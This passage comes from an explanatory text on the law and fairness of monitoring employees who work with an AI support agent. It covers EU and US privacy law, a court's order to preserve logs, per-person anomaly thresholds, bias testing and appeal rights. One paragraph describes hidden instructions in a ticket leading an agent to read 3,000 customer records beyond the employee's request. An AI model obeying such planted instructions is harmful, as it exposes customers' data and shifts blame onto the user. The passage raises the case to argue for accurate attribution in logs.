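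Human rights law also limits secret monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read an employee's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance, why it was needed, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An employee who types a personal remark to the support agent is in a similar position.

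### When a court wants the data

A company that keeps logs for a sound purpose can still lose control over how others use them. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing for copyright infringement and wanted possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted, although those users had no part in the lawsuit.

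OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, more than four months after the order was issued, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved. OpenAI's 2024 addendum had promised business customers that it would delete API data within 30 days unless the law required it to keep copies. Customers may have read that exception as a formality. The order did not affect business customers under zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their prompts.

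Since the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems directly, can also order operators within its remit to keep data and documents needed to check compliance. A deployer may face similar demands. For example, if an employee sues the furniture company over her dismissal, it may have to stop deleting the relevant traces. The company should copy those traces into separate storage rather than suspend deletion for the whole fleet, which would mean keeping 30,000 sessions a day because of one dispute.

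US law gives employers more freedom to monitor than EU law does. The US has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, and federal communications law has broad exceptions for business use and consent. Some states, including New York, require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. California comes closest to the EU. Its privacy law covers employees, gives them rights to see and delete data, and requires businesses to disclose how long they keep each category. From January 2027, Californian rules will also require businesses to provide notice and access, and usually an opt-out or an appeal, when automated technology replaces human judgement in significant decisions about people's work.

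California's law also affects monitoring across customers. Where it applies, the 2024 addendum bars OpenAI from combining personal data from different customers unless the law permits the purpose. The law allows some uses for detecting security incidents and fraud, so the clause probably doesn't prohibit a search for coordinated attacks. A general profile of everyone who uses the model would be much harder to reconcile with the clause.

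### Unusual people and the right to contest

Baselines place a heavier burden on people whose legitimate work is unusual. The employee described earlier averages 30 look-ups a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If the company uses a threshold of 45 for everybody, it wrongly flags her about once in three years. A colleague who investigates payment disputes averages 42 look-ups, with the same daily variation. She exceeds 45 on about 27% of days, or 60 times a year, without doing anything wrong.

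Comparing her with her own past would solve this, since her threshold would rise to 57. But the company would then need a longer and more detailed record of her, so fairness and data minimisation conflict here. If several people do the same job, a narrower peer group is a good compromise. If she is the only one, a written note that her role requires more look-ups may work as well as months of data.

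Some employees may stand out for reasons that the law specifically protects. An employee who uses a screen reader may send requests in an unusual rhythm, and one who observes a religious holiday may work at unusual times. The company must know who is disabled to test whether its monitor flags disabled employees more often. The 2026 amendment allows such sensitive data to be used for detecting and correcting bias, but only if this is strictly necessary, the possible bias is serious enough and no other data would work. The company must also protect the data, share it with nobody and delete it once the bias is corrected. If the company has only five disabled employees, a statistical test would reveal little, and the company would learn more by hearing each person's explanation.

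The monitor may also attribute the agent's actions to the person using it. Suppose hidden instructions in a ticket make copy 212 read 3,000 customer records while E-114 is using it. The log lists her as the requester, although she asked only for a summary. The AEPD warns against shifting responsibility for failures onto users and supervisors when the system's design is at fault. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so the company's records should distinguish what she asked for from what the agent did.

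When the GDPR permits an automated decision about someone, it gives her the right to have a human intervene, to present her side and to contest the outcome. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that such a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims that this would expose trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the company's interest against hers. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most Annex III systems, which will matter in practice once the high-risk rules apply.

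These rights don't cover every alarm, because a person makes many of the decisions and some have only minor effects. But an employee can ask to see her data and to have errors corrected. The AEPD notes that people may have a right of access to the prompts they wrote, so a company needs to be able to find those prompts in its logs.

A useful explanation would tell E-114 that she looked up 62 customers on Tuesday, most of whom had no open ticket, and that her usual number is 30. "The system detected anomalous behaviour" gives her no specific claim to respond to. The company doesn't have to publish its exact threshold, which could help a thief stay below it, but it should tell her why it has restricted her work.

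Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal and have the authority to restore her access. If she was right, the company also has to remove the false alarm from her risk score and from any running total. Otherwise it will count against her the next time her work is unusual.
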